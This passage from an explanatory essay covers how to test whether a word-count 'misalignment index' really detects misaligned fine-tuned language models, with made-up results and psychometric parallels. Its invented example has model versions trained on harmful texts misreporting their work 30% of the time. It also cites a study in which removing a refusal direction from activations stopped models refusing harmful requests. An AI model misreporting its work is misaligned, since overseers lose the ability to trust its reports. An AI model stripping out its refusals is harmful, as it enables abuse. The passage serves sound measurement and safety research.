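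Shared methods also seem to affect real evaluations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. In an analysis of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced format to whether or not an LLM judge scored the benchmark, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. The benchmarks were not designed to test every concept in every format, so the regression may not fully separate the effects of format and concept.

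Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, may measure the wrong thing. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with accuracy on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

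The engineer's choice of comparison measures matters because, as Jacobs and Wallach warn, agreement with an unvalidated measure gives false reassurance. Two programs that predict reoffending from arrest records will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Likewise, a second misalignment score that also counted "I" would agree with the index simply because both count the same word.

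### Gain over length and topic

The engineer should next compare the index with the simplest possible alternative. Suppose the casual versions write shorter answers and drift towards personal subjects, so that a classifier using only answer length and topic reaches an AUC of 0.88. If adding the index raises that to 0.91, the gain of 0.03 hardly justifies computing it, even though the index's own AUC of 0.90 is well above the 0.50 expected from chance.

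Pennebaker and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked how much their function-word index added beyond test scores and class rank. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar check for benchmarks. If a task requires a strict output format, for instance, its developers should separately test how well models follow it, so that they don't mistake a formatting failure for poor reasoning.

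A small gain over a baseline that includes length is harder to interpret if misbehaviour affects length. A model that skips part of its work may write shorter answers as a result, and the baseline will then detect the skipped work from length. Even so, a word count works nearly as well as the index in that case, which is a reason not to use the index.

### New models and rare cases

Testing on new answers from the same 50 versions would be too easy, since each version's habits would appear in both the training and the test data. The engineer should hold back whole versions, whole subjects and preferably a different company's model for testing. If the AUC falls to 0.70 on another model, whose harmful training texts were only slightly more casual than its harmless ones, any claim about fine-tuned models in general fails.

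The number of models matters more than the number of answers. Ten thousand answers from two versions can be used to measure precisely how differently the two write, but not to show that misalignment is the reason. Even 50 versions may provide less independent evidence than they seem to, since versions trained on the same data resemble each other. Desai and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by grouping their 53 models into 31 families when they calculated margins of error.

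Test prompts can also be too few or too similar. Gupta and colleagues point out that many studies of emergent misalignment test models on about 50 questions, and some on fewer than 10. Research on human lies also draws on a narrow range of material. In the review by Loconte and colleagues, 42% of the reports used fake reviews and 64% studied outright fabrication, although real liars more often add a false detail to a true account. A detector could pass every test on new fake reviews and still be useless for a witness statement with one false detail.

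The last check is to estimate what share of flags would be correct in actual use. If 1% of a developer's updates are misaligned, and the cut-off for a measure with an AUC of 0.90 wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 10% of the flags will be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. An hour of extra testing may be worthwhile, but withdrawing ten models to stop one misaligned one probably isn't.

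### Changing style and behaviour separately

All of these checks leave open whether misalignment causes any of the difference in the index. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than an ordinary retest. In one of their examples, people take the same test twice, once told to answer truthfully and once told to impress an employer. If a person's scores differ widely, they are a poor guide to how that person typically behaves.

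The engineer can also vary style and behaviour independently. The original 50 versions were trained on either harmless formal texts or harmful casual texts. To fill in the missing combinations, the engineer has the manuals rewritten as casual posts and the harmful posts rewritten as formal prose, then trains 25 versions on each. The table shows made-up results for all 100 versions. The index is measured in within-group standard deviations, with the first group set to zero.

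| Training texts | Average index | Work misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, formal | 0.00 | 2% |
| Harmless, casual | 1.63 | 2% |
| Harmful, formal | 0.18 | 30% |
| Harmful, casual | 1.81 | 30% |

A valid measure of character should follow the last column. If two groups misreport their work equally often and behave alike in every other test, there is no sign that their dispositions differ, so a large gap in their scores must come from something else. Groups that behave very differently do differ in disposition, and their scores should reflect this even if they write in the same style.

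The index does the opposite, rising by 1.63 when only the style changes and by 0.18 when only the behaviour changes. The original AUC of 0.90 came from comparing the first row with the last, where both style and behaviour had changed. Once style is matched, the AUC is 0.55. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so the index may contain no information about misalignment. If the next harmful dataset is formal and the next harmless one casual, the index will pick the wrong version in about 85% of pairs.

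This design also lets the engineer estimate how much of the variation in a score comes from the construct. Cronbach and Meehl wanted the same estimate but could usually set only rough limits on it. For example, if a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. The engineer can calculate the shares directly because the groups are equal in size and cover every combination. Style accounts for about 40% of the variance in the index and behaviour for about 0.5%. The rest is variation between versions with the same kind of training.

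With enough versions, a difference of 0.18 becomes easy to detect. The extra data would make the effect of style just as clear, though, and that effect would still be nine times as large.

Two mistakes could spoil the experiment. The first is to pair versions that have the same MTLD and the same rate of "I". The index contains only those counts, so the AUC would be 0.50 by construction. Matching the style of the training texts is fairer, because misalignment can then still change a model's writing, if it has that effect. The second mistake is to assume that rewriting the training texts does not change the model's behaviour. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models to sound warm made them less accurate, so the engineer has to repeat the behavioural tests on every new version.

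Published studies have already used parts of this design. Kumar varied style by adding pirate speech to a test of deception probes, which exposed a weakness that near-perfect AUCs had hidden. Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, varied the attribute instead. He wanted LIWC to replace trained coders, who read stories for signs that the writer is motivated by power, achievement or affiliation. Coding stories from 100 writers can take two coders more than 80 hours combined. In both American and German samples, Schultheiss found LIWC categories that agreed with the coders and were distinct from what the writers reported about their own motives. In a second study, the LIWC scores changed when an experiment aroused the motive.

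This is much better evidence than a correlation alone, and shows that a word count can pass a causal test. But the categories Schultheiss expected to work mostly covered content, such as friends or achievement, and the writers were all telling stories about pictures. An earlier researcher had warned that word lists fitted to one set of pictures might do worse on other texts. The checks Schultheiss set out also do not include changing a writer's style while leaving the motive alone.

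### How much evidence does each use need?

Few uses of a style measure require it to pass every test. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each.

| Use | Evidence needed | Does the invented index qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a corpus | A sound counting rule, control for length, stable results | Yes, if the description stays with vocabulary and "I" |
| Finding confounds in a test set | Accuracy on held-out texts from that set | Yes |
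| Flagging a change for review | Stability on fixed prompts, a known false-alarm rate, a cheap review | Yes, as a sign that the writing has changed |
| Judging a person or a model | All the tests above, the crossed design, and evidence from outside the text | No |

The second row shows why the engineer's failure is useful. Two simple counts separate the harmful versions from the harmless ones with an AUC of 0.90, so any detector that the developer trains on those versions could succeed by learning style. The developer should fix the training texts before testing anything more sophisticated on them.

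Gupta and colleagues propose a similar match between evidence and use for research on misalignment. Evidence of what a model does can justify monitoring it or disclosing a problem. Evidence that the behaviour causes harm in realistic settings strengthens the case for restricting the model. Claims about why the behaviour happens, including claims about intent, need experiments that rule out other explanations. As a good example, they cite a 2024 study that found a direction in the activations of several models that seemed to control refusal. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their general abilities hardly changed. The index falls below the lowest of these levels because it describes how a model writes and doesn't record anything harmful that it did.

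One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They answer that people may act on uncertain evidence if they describe it as uncertain. A developer who sees the index jump after an update could reasonably delay the release for a day of behavioural tests. The developer should tell the safety team that the model's writing has changed and that nobody yet knows whether its behaviour has.
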